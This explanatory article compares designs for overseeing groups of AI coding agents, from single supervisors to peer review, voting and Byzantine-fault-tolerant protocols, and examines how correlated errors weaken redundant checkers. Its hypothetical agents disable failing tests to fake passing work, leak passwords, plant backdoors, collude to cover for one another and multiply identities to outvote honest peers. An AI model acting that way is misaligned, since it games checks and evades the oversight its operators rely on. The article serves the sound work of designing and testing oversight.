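# Single supervisors or mutual checks in overseeing groups of AI agents

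## Single supervisors, peer checks and the designs between them

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions over many steps, usually through software tools, to complete a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. An agent collective is a set of agents that share a task, a workspace or a channel of communication, so that what one agent does can depend on what another did, for example through a message or a file that both edit. Ten running copies of one model, each with its own task and its own record of the work so far, count as ten agents, and all ten share any flaw in the model.

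So far, collectives are mostly found in software development. Few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 connect agents to one another on purpose, and the main exception is coding. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote a 100,000-line compiler in two weeks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents at Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, wrote over a million lines of a web browser in close to a week. Reading that browser code at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take a person more than 170 working days.

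The volume of work is the main reason people hand part of the oversight to AI models. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), code output per engineer at the company had grown 200 percent in a year and review had become a bottleneck, so a team of agents now examines nearly every change. Boonstra's *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (2026) describes the same shift at Google. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a figure from the code-hosting site GitHub that more than one in five reviews there involves an agent. Reid and colleagues also point out that people who face a stream of approval requests tend to start trusting the machine by default, and that the reasoning behind a group's decision is scattered across many agents' records, with no single complete log.

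### Who assigns the work and who checks it

Coordination means deciding which agent does what, while oversight means deciding whether the result is acceptable and stopping it if it is not. Much of the literature treats these as one job. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, uses "supervisor" for a model that routes tasks to specialist workers. In *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent agent behavior, the central orchestrator assigns subtasks, monitors progress and decides when to stop. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines coordination as centralized when one controller keeps control of planning, assignment, review and the merging of results.

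Working systems show that assigning tasks and checking work can be handled separately, with only one of them centralized. Carlini's team of agents had no orchestrator. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, and mostly picked whatever problem looked most obvious. Checking was centralized, however. When new features began to break old ones, Carlini added an automated pipeline that tests every change against the existing code. Cursor's browser project was nearly the reverse. Planner agents created the tasks, and workers completed them and pushed the results straight to a shared branch of the code. An earlier version had an "integrator" agent for quality control, but the team dropped it because, Lin says, it created more bottlenecks than it solved. A judge agent remained, but it decided at the end of each cycle whether work should continue. Fortune (2026)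 likened the arrangement to a software team, which fits the planning, but most software teams also have someone who approves a change before it is merged.

Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee (2025), in *Where Should Control Reside in Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems?*, put the question of placement directly and give three possible answers:

- **Centralized:** one controller assigns tasks, manages their order and evaluates the final output. Decisions are easy to trace, but the controller can become a bottleneck as agents join, and its failure may stop the whole system.
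- **Distributed:** each agent checks its own output as soon as it finishes, against criteria in its instructions, and retries up to a fixed number of times. One broken agent leaves the rest running. The rules may drift apart between agents, however, and the root cause of an error takes longer to find.
- **Hybrid:** a central planner stays in place, and extra checks run only when confidence is low or a preset rule calls for them. This takes careful tuning.

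Caldeira and Sinha Banerjee's scheme is a useful start, but its central controller again does both jobs, and in its distributed version each agent checks itself. An agent that misunderstands a rule will probably misapply it in both the work and the check, and no other agent reviews the result. The scheme does not include peer checks, meaning reviews, votes, warnings or reports by one agent on another of the same standing. In the hybrid version, an agent that is wrong but confident may never trigger the extra check.

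### Four questions and 100 agents

A useful description of a design therefore states who sees the agents' work, who judges it, who can stop it, and who checks the checker. A label like "central" or "hybrid" gives little of this information by itself.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a monitor that OpenAI runs over its own coding agents. After a session ends, a model reads the agents' tool use and internal reasoning and flags suspicious cases for people to judge. Because the model reads the session only afterward, it cannot stop a harmful action while it happens. The human reviewers will notice the model's false alarms but not the violations it misses, because this process sends them only the cases it flags.

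Now suppose that a company runs 100 coding agents, each of which submits one change a day to a single codebase. Most changes are fine. A few break the company's rules: one agent switches off a failing test so that its work appears to pass, another copies a password into a public file, a third adds a hidden way into the system. The first of these is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The company owns every agent and can impose any design it likes. (In the terms of Reid and colleagues this is "singular governance", the easiest of three settings. The harder ones involve agents of several organizations under shared rules, or agents on the open internet with no common authority.)

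| Design | Who sees the work? | Who judges it? | Who can stop it? | Who checks the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single supervisor | One model reads all 100 changes | The supervisor | The supervisor | Nobody in the group; at best a human |
| Tree of supervisors | Ten team supervisors read ten changes each; a top supervisor reads their reports | The team supervisor first, then the top | Both levels | The top checks the ten; nobody in the group checks the top |
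| Peer review | Two other agents read each change | Those two reviewers | Either reviewer, by veto | Other agents, if they can read the reviews |
| Voting | Five agents read each change | The five, by majority | Any three of them | The other voters, by outvoting |
| Debate before a judge | Two agents read the change; the judge reads their arguments | The judge | The judge | The debaters check each other; nobody in the group checks the judge |

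Of the five designs, only the single supervisor sees every change. This matters when two changes are harmless separately but open a security hole together, because a checker that reads them one at a time will pass both. But the company must decide in advance whether, if the supervisor stops responding, all work stops or all 100 changes go in unread.

The tree cuts each team supervisor's reading to a tenth, but the top supervisor now works from reports. If the two dangerous halves come from different teams, nobody sees them together unless a report happens to include the right detail. A faulty team supervisor can approve its own team's ten changes and report them as clean, but it has no power over the other ninety.

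*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives a formal account of peer review. It models a collective decision as a series of moves, some of which lead to harm. An agent is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A procedure ensures *k*-oversight if every harmful outcome has at least *k* responsible agents. (*k* + 1)-oversight defends against *k* colluding rogue agents, so two-oversight defends against one rogue agent.

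When a rule-breaking change enters the codebase under one supervisor, two agents are responsible by this measure. The author could have written a proper change, and the supervisor could have refused this one. If two reviewers each have a veto, three agents are responsible. Majority voting can reduce the number to one, because if all five voters approve, none of them could have blocked the change alone, and only the author is responsible. Mohsen and Naumov also prove that if any division of control achieves *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents does too. By this measure, adding agents makes a group safer only if they have real power to prevent the harm.

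However, the measure counts powers and assumes that whoever holds a veto would recognize the violation. A reviewer that overlooks the backdoor is formally responsible but no help in practice. Vetoes also let one faulty reviewer hold up any amount of proper work.

That drawback is the usual argument for a vote. A quorum is the number of agreeing votes a group needs before it acts. With a quorum of three out of five, two bad voters can neither force a change nor block one, provided the other three judge correctly. Voting loses much of its value under correlated error, when checkers go wrong on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. It also needs protection against Byzantine faults, in which part of the system behaves arbitrarily, for instance by telling different voters different things. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the votes until every agent has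 voted, because language models lean toward the apparent majority view.

Hybrid oversight combines peer checks with a supervisor, judge or human who has the last word. One form is debate, in which one agent argues for admitting a change and another argues against it. Each side has a reason to expose what the other leaves out, which is meant to let the judge decide well without reading everything. In another form, two peers would review every change and call in a supervisor only when they disagree. The supervisor would then read far less, but would never see a violation that both reviewers had missed.

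### Supervisors that share the agents' weaknesses

In all of these designs the checkers are language models, often the same model as the agents they check. Systems commonly place supervisory agents between human operators and working agents, with the power to flag anomalies and suspend the work. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, a taxonomy of the risks that arise when models interact, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue that such supervision cannot be enough. A supervisor represents the world in much the same way as the agents below it, so it can inherit their biases. It also reads their output, which puts it inside the same feedback loop. Adding supervisors may only move the problem up a level, because supervisors that align with one another's judgments can fail together or collude. They therefore call for different kinds of oversight signal, more than one path of observation, and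 a clear separation of authority among supervisors.

Their own proposal is closer to peer checking. Agents would rate one another's compliance with the rules and give less weight to those that score badly, while separate roles would write the rules, interpret them and carry out the work. But the objection about shared weaknesses applies to peers at least as strongly as to a supervisor. For groups of dozens to hundreds of agents, the same taxonomy lists the risk of "false consensus", in which similar models settle early on the same wrong conclusion and their agreement hides the error. The proposal is also deliberately abstract and includes no experiment.

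Reid and colleagues, approaching oversight from practice, raise a similar concern that a model grading other models' work may make the same mistakes as they do, or flatter them. Some of their remedies come from ordinary organizations, such as preventing any single actor from both starting and approving a consequential action, and giving reviewers the authority to halt an agent, withdraw its access to tools and undo what it did. They also address the fourth question directly by suggesting a test for human reviewers, in which known-bad cases are slipped into the approval queue to count how many the reviewers catch. A company could test a supervising model in the same way. Both taxonomies explain how oversight can fail, but neither compares how often it fails under different designs.

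### Three concerns

The oldest objection to central control is that the overseer can fail. A lone supervisor is a single point of failure, meaning that its failure alone disables the whole system of oversight. With peer review, one broken reviewer affects only the changes it reviews. But a company with a single supervisor can concentrate its effort on one part instead of maintaining a hundred reviewers. It can give the supervisor the strongest model, test it heavily and have a human work alongside it. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026), a taxonomy of medical agents, credits central orchestration with consistency and clear points of intervention, and warns that looser arrangements may be less reliable where safety is critical.

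Collusion is coordination between agents, or between agents and overseers, that defeats the purpose of keeping them separate. Under one supervisor, a dishonest author needs only the supervisor as an accomplice, and the same supervisor can cover for all 100 agents. Under peer review, the author needs both of its reviewers. If the company draws them at random from the other 99 agents, an author with exactly two accomplices gets both of them about once in 4,851 changes. This seems to favor peer review strongly, provided that collusion requires an arrangement between particular agents. If all 100 are copies of one model with a tendency to cover for each other, any reviewers drawn will be accomplices, and an outside supervisor built on a different model looks better.

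Peer checks also have an advantage as the group grows, because each agent's workload can stay the same. A supervisor that reads 100 changes a day has to read 1,000 when the group grows tenfold, while an agent that reviews two a day still reviews two. Peer checks take more reviews in total, however, with 200 a day in the smaller group against the supervisor's 100. If every agent checks every other agent, the total is 9,900 reviews for 100 agents and 999,000 for 1,000. Each reviewer's two changes also fall from 2 percent of the day's work to 0.2 percent, so it is less likely to notice that separate changes combine into something harmful. The supervisor sees all the changes, but only as long as it can keep up with the reading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends central designs for teams of three to five agents, although the supervisor it describes also has to route every task.

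## What fault-tolerance theorems guarantee

A three-out-of-five vote tolerates two bad voters only if all five voters read the same change and something reliable counts the votes. Without a trusted counter, the voters have to tell one another how they voted, and a bad voter can send "approve" to one voter and "reject" to another. Computer scientists worked out around 1980 how large a group must be to reach agreement despite this.

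Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, present the question as a story. Several generals surround a city and communicate only by messenger. The loyal ones must settle on a common plan, but some of the generals are traitors who may send anything to anyone. The problem comes down to how one general, the commander, gets an order to the others, the lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

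- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

The generals can use this to hold a group vote. Each general takes a turn as commander and sends out an opinion. Every loyal general ends up with the same list of opinions and takes the majority. In a group of AI agents, the commander would be whichever agent is reporting its vote or a test result. A traitor is an agent with a Byzantine fault, whether from malice, a bug or a hijacked prompt. In this literature, an honest agent is one that follows the procedure.

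### Why three cannot agree and four can

A commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. In the first case, the commander is loyal and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the commander ordered a retreat. The second condition requires Lieutenant 1 to attack.

Now suppose the commander is the traitor and orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was "retreat". Lieutenant 1 has received the same messages as before, so he cannot tell the two situations apart and must attack again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2, who heard "retreat" from the commander, must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants now do opposite things, which breaks the first condition. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments like this often mislead, and cite a rigorous proof they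 had published two years earlier.

A fourth general is enough to solve the problem. The commander sends the order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what it received, and each then takes the majority of the three values it holds. If the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 3 is the traitor, Lieutenants 1 and 2 each hold two true copies of the order and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and relay honestly. They all hold the same three values, however contradictory, and reach the same result. (If there is no majority, they all retreat.)

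In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to cope with *f* traitors. Four agents thus tolerate one faulty member, five still tolerate only one, and seven tolerate two. The proof relies on the fact that three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Suppose 3*f* generals could cope with *f* traitors. Then three generals could each simulate *f* of them, and a single traitor among the three would control only *f* of the simulated generals. The three could therefore cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same bound holds if the generals only have to agree approximately, for instance on a time of attack to within ten minutes.

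If the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a signature, the loyal generals can agree on an order however many traitors there are. The argument about three generals no longer applies, because it depends on Lieutenant 1 being unable to find out who lied. When the commander signs each order, a lieutenant cannot invent one, and if the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants will find out when they compare them.

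But this result requires that a general can detect a missing message, which in practice means a known maximum delay. It also guarantees only that everyone works from the same list of votes. If three of five voters are traitors, the two loyal ones will see the same votes, but the traitors can still outvote them.

### A leader that the group can replace

The original solutions require a very large number of messages. By Lamport and colleagues' formula, sending one order among ten generals with three traitors can take 3,024 messages, and among 100 generals with 33 traitors about 10<sup>65</sup>. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, Castro and Liskov (1999) presented an algorithm efficient enough to run a fault-tolerant file system. On a benchmark that simulates software development, the system was 3 percent slower than a standard file system.

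Their protocol runs a service on *n* = 3*f* + 1 computers, called replicas, which must carry out the same requests in the same order. One replica is the leader. A request goes through four steps:

1. **Proposal.** A client sends the request to the leader, which gives it the next number in the sequence and announces this to the other replicas.
2. **First vote.** Each replica checks that it has not already accepted a different request under that number, then tells all the others that it accepts. A replica that holds the leader's announcement and 2*f* matching acceptances knows that a quorum of 2*f* + 1 supports the proposal.
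3. **Second vote.** The replica tells all the others that it has seen this quorum. Once it holds 2*f* + 1 such messages, it carries out the request, after any with lower numbers.
4. **Reply.** Every replica sends its result directly to the client, which accepts a result when *f* + 1 replicas have returned it. At least one of those must be honest.

The first vote fixes the order under one leader. The second preserves that order if the leader changes, because enough replicas then have a record that the first vote reached a quorum.

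A replica starts a timer when it receives a request. If the request is not carried out in time, the replica stops cooperating with the leader and calls for the next one in a fixed rotation. The new leader takes over once it has such calls from 2*f* other replicas. Each call includes proof of the requests that had already passed the first vote, and the new leader must propose those again under their old numbers. The other replicas check this by working out for themselves which requests it should propose. A change takes calls from at least *f* + 1 replicas, so the faulty ones cannot remove a working leader alone. Since at most *f* replicas are faulty, the rotation can never produce more than *f* faulty leaders in a row.

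| | 4 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty members tolerated (*f*) | 1 | 33 |
| Quorum (2*f* + 1) | 3 | 67 |
| Smallest overlap between two quorums | 2 | 34 |
| Honest members in that overlap, at least | 1 | 1 |
| Messages between replicas per request | 24 | 19,800 |

The protocol is safe because any two quorums overlap. In a group of 100, two quorums of 67 share at least 67 + 67 − 100 = 34 members. At most 33 members can be faulty, so at least one honest member belongs to both quorums. An honest member never accepts two different requests under the same number, so two conflicting decisions cannot both pass. No other quorum size works if the group has to tolerate 33 faults. Two quorums of 66 might share only 32 members, all of them faulty, and a quorum of 68 would need the vote of at least one faulty member, which could block every decision by staying silent.

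The message count is 2*n*(*n* − 1), so it grows with the square of the group's size. A thousand agents would exchange almost two million messages per request. These messages are short, and for AI agents the work behind each vote probably takes more computation than sending them. Every replica processes every request, so if the 100 coding agents of the earlier example formed one such group, they would carry out 10,000 reviews a day, while a single supervisor carries out 100.

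Having a committee of four agents review each change would cut the number of reviews to 400, but the guarantee would then depend on which agents were drawn. A committee of four can tolerate only one faulty agent. If 33 of the 100 agents are faulty, a randomly drawn committee contains two or more of them about 40 percent of the time. With five faulty agents, this happens about 1 percent of the time, so small committees make sense mainly where faults are rare.

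The protocol combines central and peer oversight. It always has a leader, but the leader only makes proposals, and a quorum decides on them. The group can remove a leader that stalls, so a leader's failure delays the system instead of disabling it.

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that when language models rely on a leader, each failed leader forces another round of slow model calls, and a quorum may approve the leader's mediocre answer when another agent has a better one. They propose a leaderless protocol in which one set of agents writes answers in parallel, a second set scores them all, and a robust average of the scores determines the winner. This protocol needs an honest majority in each set, signed messages and a known limit on delays. The robust average keeps a dishonest minority from shifting the scores far, but it cannot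 help if the honest evaluators are poor judges.

### Do AI agents meet the assumptions?

The theorems place few limits on what the faulty members may do. Castro and Liskov allow an adversary that coordinates all of them and delays messages between the others. The guarantee therefore holds even when the faulty members collude, as long as they number no more than *f*. It does not hold above that number, so it depends mostly on the assumptions about which members become faulty, and when.

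The guarantees hold only if the share of replicas that are faulty at the same time stays within a fixed limit. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and advise giving each one different software, a different root password and a different administrator. Their later journal article, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), adds that replication brings little benefit when failures are strongly correlated. Suppose each of four reviewers misjudges 5 percent of changes. If their errors are independent, two or more of them are wrong together on about 1.4 percent of changes. If all four are copies with the same blind spots, they are all wrong on the same 5 percent, so four reviews are no more reliable than one. The theorems don't establish how often real models make the same errors, so this has to be measured.

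A second difficulty is that faults can spread. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the standard theory assumes a fixed number of faulty members, but a malicious instruction can pass from agent to agent. It concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to such networks at all, which seems too strong. The 2002 protocol restarts each replica at intervals from a clean state, and it tolerates any number of faults over the system's lifetime if fewer than a third of the replicas become faulty within a short "window of vulnerability", which can be a few minutes. Restarting an AI agent from a clean state would remove a malicious instruction from its working memory, but not a flaw that the model acquired in training, because the restarted copy has the same flaw. The protocol also fails if an instruction reaches 34 of 100 agents within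 one window.

Castro and Liskov require replicas to be deterministic, meaning that they give the same output on the same input. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an agent may approve a change in one run and reject it in the next. This need not affect the mechanics of the protocol, because ordinary software can count votes, check signatures and run timers, leaving the model to supply only its vote. But prompted models that handle the exchange themselves can fail to agree even when far fewer than a third are faulty. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that conventional filtering algorithms restore agreement.

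Honest generals can end up with the same list of opinions even when their own opinions differ, but Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting makes a system reliable only if all the working parts compute the same output. With 100 agents and a quorum of 67, the 67 honest agents are just enough to approve a good change. If one of them rejects it by mistake, the 33 faulty agents can block it by not voting.

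Castro and Liskov have a method for choosing values on which replicas naturally differ, such as clock time. The leader picks a value and the others test it against a fixed rule, or everyone takes the median of 2*f* + 1 proposals. The same method could work for checking whether a change passes its tests, but no fixed rule settles whether the change contains a backdoor.

**Identities that cannot be multiplied.** Every count so far assumes that each agent has one vote. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows how easily this assumption fails among strangers on a network. Without a central authority, two parties can directly prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within the same short period. Even then, a party with ten times the minimum computing power can pass as ten. If the tests happen at different times, one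 party can take them in turn and pass as any number. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers does not solve the problem, because a large enough set of faulty members can vouch for any number of invented identities.

A system that tolerates a third of its identities being faulty can tolerate far fewer faulty agents if each one holds several identities. For example, one faulty agent in a group of 100 exceeds the limit if the group admits it under 50 names. This is a realistic worry where agents can start copies of themselves.

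A company that owns all its agents can prevent Sybil attacks by issuing each agent a single identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that this kind of trusted certification is the most commonly cited solution, and says Douceur proved it is the only one that could eliminate the attack completely. Even a system that relies only on peer checks therefore needs a central registry. The registry doesn't judge the agents' work, but whoever controls it decides which agents can vote. The agents must also keep their signing keys secret from one another, which may be difficult in a shared workspace. Certificates show only that agents are separate, and two separate agents may still run on the same model.

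### Agreement on a wrong verdict

If all of these assumptions hold, the honest agents will agree, but they may agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that when a sensor is faulty, their solution can at most ensure that every processor uses the same meaningless reading. In Castro and Liskov's file system, a user with permission to write to a shared file can fill it with garbage, and the honest replicas will all store the same garbage. Their protocol has no step for checking whether a permitted request is a good idea.

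*Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that a group decision by language models can have, none of which implies the next. First, all honest members record the same outcome. Second, the outcome carries enough valid signatures. Third, the recorded reasoning is close in meaning to that of the honest members who supported it. Fourth, the verdict is the one the honest members would have reached.

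Their own protocol produced a case with the first three properties but not the fourth. Ten agents, two of them faulty, judged whether some evidence supported a claim about the climate. Five honest agents found the evidence insufficient, and three found that it supported the claim. The two faulty agents also voted "support", which tied the vote at five to five. The protocol's published rule for ties favored "support", and the five signatures on that side met the required quorum of 2*f* + 1. The protocol therefore produced a valid certificate for the honest minority's view, even though the reference answer in the test data matched the honest majority's answer of "insufficient".

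The quorum size was part of the problem. A quorum of 2*f* + 1 guarantees that any two quorums share an honest member when the group has exactly 3*f* + 1 members. For two faults, that means a quorum of five in a group of seven. In a group of ten, two sets of five need not overlap. A quorum of seven would have left this round undecided. Xu and colleagues instead repaired the protocol by requiring the winning side to lead by at least one vote, which rules out ties. A lead of more than *f* votes would guarantee that the verdict is the most common one among the honest agents, because it would still lead if every faulty vote were removed. They decided against that stricter rule because it leaves more rounds undecided.

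Even this fourth property requires only that a verdict match the opinion of the honest agents, whether or not that opinion is correct. If all 67 honest reviewers in a group of 100 overlook a backdoor, the change passes with a full quorum. The theorems protect the honest members' judgment from interference by the others, but they don't guarantee that the judgment is good.

### Proposals to apply the theorems to AI safety

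deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, make the most direct proposal. They would have 3*f* + 1 AI modules take each critical decision, with a consensus protocol between them, and would build the modules from different designs and training data. Their model is the Space Shuttle, which ran four redundant computers that could outvote a deviant one. Because all four ran the same software, a fifth computer with independently written software stood by as a backup.

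The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments. It acknowledges that modules with a shared bias could consistently agree on a bad decision, and one of its examples shows why this matters. Four of five modules in a self-driving car identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, one identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. Driving on is right only if the four are right, which the theorem does not establish. A safer design would require a quorum to drive on but let far fewer votes stop the car, though it would also cause more false alarms. The equivalent for code is to accept a change only if a quorum approves it.

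Other proposals try to do better than the one-third bound. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that groups of language models stayed reliable with six of seven members "malicious". This result does not exceed the bound, which concerns the worst that a coordinated adversary could do. The malicious members were weaker models that made more mistakes, and the tests measured accuracy on ten questions per task. Zheng and colleagues then give more weight to confident agents. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) objects that the version in which agents state their own confidence trusts faulty agents to report it honestly.

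*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lowers the requirement from 3*f* + 1 agents to 2*f* + 1 by treating wrong answers as crashes. The comparison is doubtful because a crashed computer sends no answer, while a mistaken model still votes. But the lower number can be justified if one trusted program gives every agent the same input and counts the votes, since no agent can then send different things to different others. If the *f* + 1 honest agents answer alike, they will outvote the *f* faulty ones, so five agents can tolerate two faults. The Byzantine bound requires *f* more agents because it assumes there is no such program. A company that already has a pipeline for merging code will probably prefer to have the pipeline count the votes, but the pipeline then becomes a single point of failure and needs its own protection.

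## How much extra checkers help when their errors are shared

A fault-tolerant vote preserves the honest checkers' verdicts, so its value depends on how often those verdicts are wrong. A checker can miss a violation or raise a false alarm by flagging proper work. Suppose one checker misses 10 percent of violations and raises false alarms on 5 percent of proper changes, and the company adds two more checkers with the same error rates.

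### Three checkers instead of one

If the three checkers err independently and any one of them can block a change, a violation gets through only when all three miss it, which happens in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of cases, or 0.1 percent. A proper change must now pass all three, which happens in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 of cases, so the other 14.3 percent of proper changes are false alarms.

If a majority decides, a violation gets through when at least two of the three checkers miss it. The probability that exactly two miss it is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, with the factor of 3 because any of the three could be the one that notices. Adding the 0.001 probability that all three miss it gives 2.8 percent. The same calculation for false alarms gives 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.7 percent.

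Now give the checkers a shared blind spot. On 30 percent of cases all three return the same verdict, as if one checker had voted three times, and on the other 70 percent they err independently. When any one can block, the misses come from two places:

- Cases with a common verdict: 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030
- All other cases: 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0007

The total is 0.0307, so the miss rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 3.1 percent. The other rules change in the same way:

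| Rule | Misses, independent | False alarms, independent | Misses, blind spot | False alarms, blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three can block | 0.1% | 14.3% | 3.1% | 11.5% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| All three must object to block | 27.1% | 0.01% | 22.0% | 1.5% |

Three checkers, each with a veto, still miss far less than one does, but adding more hardly helps. Going from three to ten lowers misses only from 3.07 to 3.00 percent, while raising false alarms from 11.5 to about 30 percent. Adding checkers can't bring misses below 3 percent, because they all reach the same verdict in the cases where their errors are shared.

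In this simple model, the size of the blind spot equals the correlation between any two checkers' errors, so a blind spot of 30 percent means a correlation of 0.3. The correlation is 0 when checkers err independently and 1 when they err on exactly the same cases. This gives a rough scale for reading the measurements below.

### When to use a veto and when to use a vote

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches certainty as the group grows. In the example, a majority of nine checkers would miss 0.09 percent of violations if their errors were independent, but 3.1 percent with the blind spot.

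The theorem also implies that if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If a backdoor is so well hidden that each checker has only a 40 percent chance of noticing it, a majority of three independent checkers catches it 35 percent of the time, which is worse than one checker alone. A veto by any one of the three catches it 78 percent of the time. Checkers can have an average miss rate of 10 percent and still do this badly on hard cases, if most cases are easy.

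*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organizing people who sometimes accept bad projects and sometimes reject good ones. In what it calls a hierarchy, a project needs everyone's approval, while in a polyarchy any one person can approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones. By this definition, three peers who each hold a veto form a hierarchy, even though none outranks the others. An agent that can take a rejected change to other reviewers until one approves it is working in a polyarchy. This is the last row of the table, where 27 percent of violations get through even when the reviewers err independently.

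Committees fall between the two. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), Sah and Stiglitz worked out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given the costs of evaluation and of each kind of error.

The same comparison applies to the 100 coding agents. Suppose two of their 100 daily changes break a rule, which gives 100 violations and 4,900 proper changes in 50 days. With the blind spot, three checkers who can each veto a change miss about 3 violations and raise 563 false alarms, while the same checkers deciding by majority miss about 5 and raise 98. The veto therefore raises about 245 more false alarms for each extra violation it stops. That rate may be acceptable when the rule keeps out backdoors but far too high when it enforces a naming convention.

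Vetoes are therefore better suited to rare, catastrophic errors and majority votes to frequent, minor ones. Rarity by itself counts against a veto, because if violations were ten times rarer, each one stopped would come with about ten times as many false alarms. The damage prevented has to be large enough to justify them. A company could require unanimous approval for changes to passwords or access rights and use a majority vote for everything else.

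### Programs written separately fail together

Engineers faced the problem of shared errors decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

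Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their results with those of a trusted reference program.

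Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such tests if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program, and each of the common faults they first examined appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line.

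Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions may still be more reliable than one, but less reliable than the theory predicts. They also noted that the result came from one small problem.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents on the same problem. It used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of those failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against 115 expected if failures were independent. The comparison across all 48 programs understates the overlap because one very bad program raises the expected number. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, there were 419 joint failures, against about 5 expected.

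Most of the failures had a single cause. Under the specification, programs must check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents computed the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority of three. More than half of the 387 came from one very bad program, which the other two programs in a group could outvote. Voting removed errors that only one program made but not those that several programs shared, and the worst group still failed on 419 inputs.

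### Language models make the same mistakes

These experiments tested agents that write code, and checking may differ from writing. Tests of language models on questions with known answers are closer to the checker's task, since they record each model's verdicts.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. In a second set of 349 models, whose questions had up to ten options, the rate of agreement on wrong answers was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

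A shared developer explained only a little of this. In the first set, it added about 2 percentage points to the agreement between two models, while raising either model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5. But the measure doesn't carry over directly to oversight, because two checkers that wrongly pass a change have necessarily given the same answer. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the useful measure is how often both are wrong at once.

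*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Its score is the observed agreement minus the expected agreement, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. Two checkers that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of yes-or-no cases if they were independent. If they agree on 91 percent instead, the score is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full version for multiple-choice questions also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

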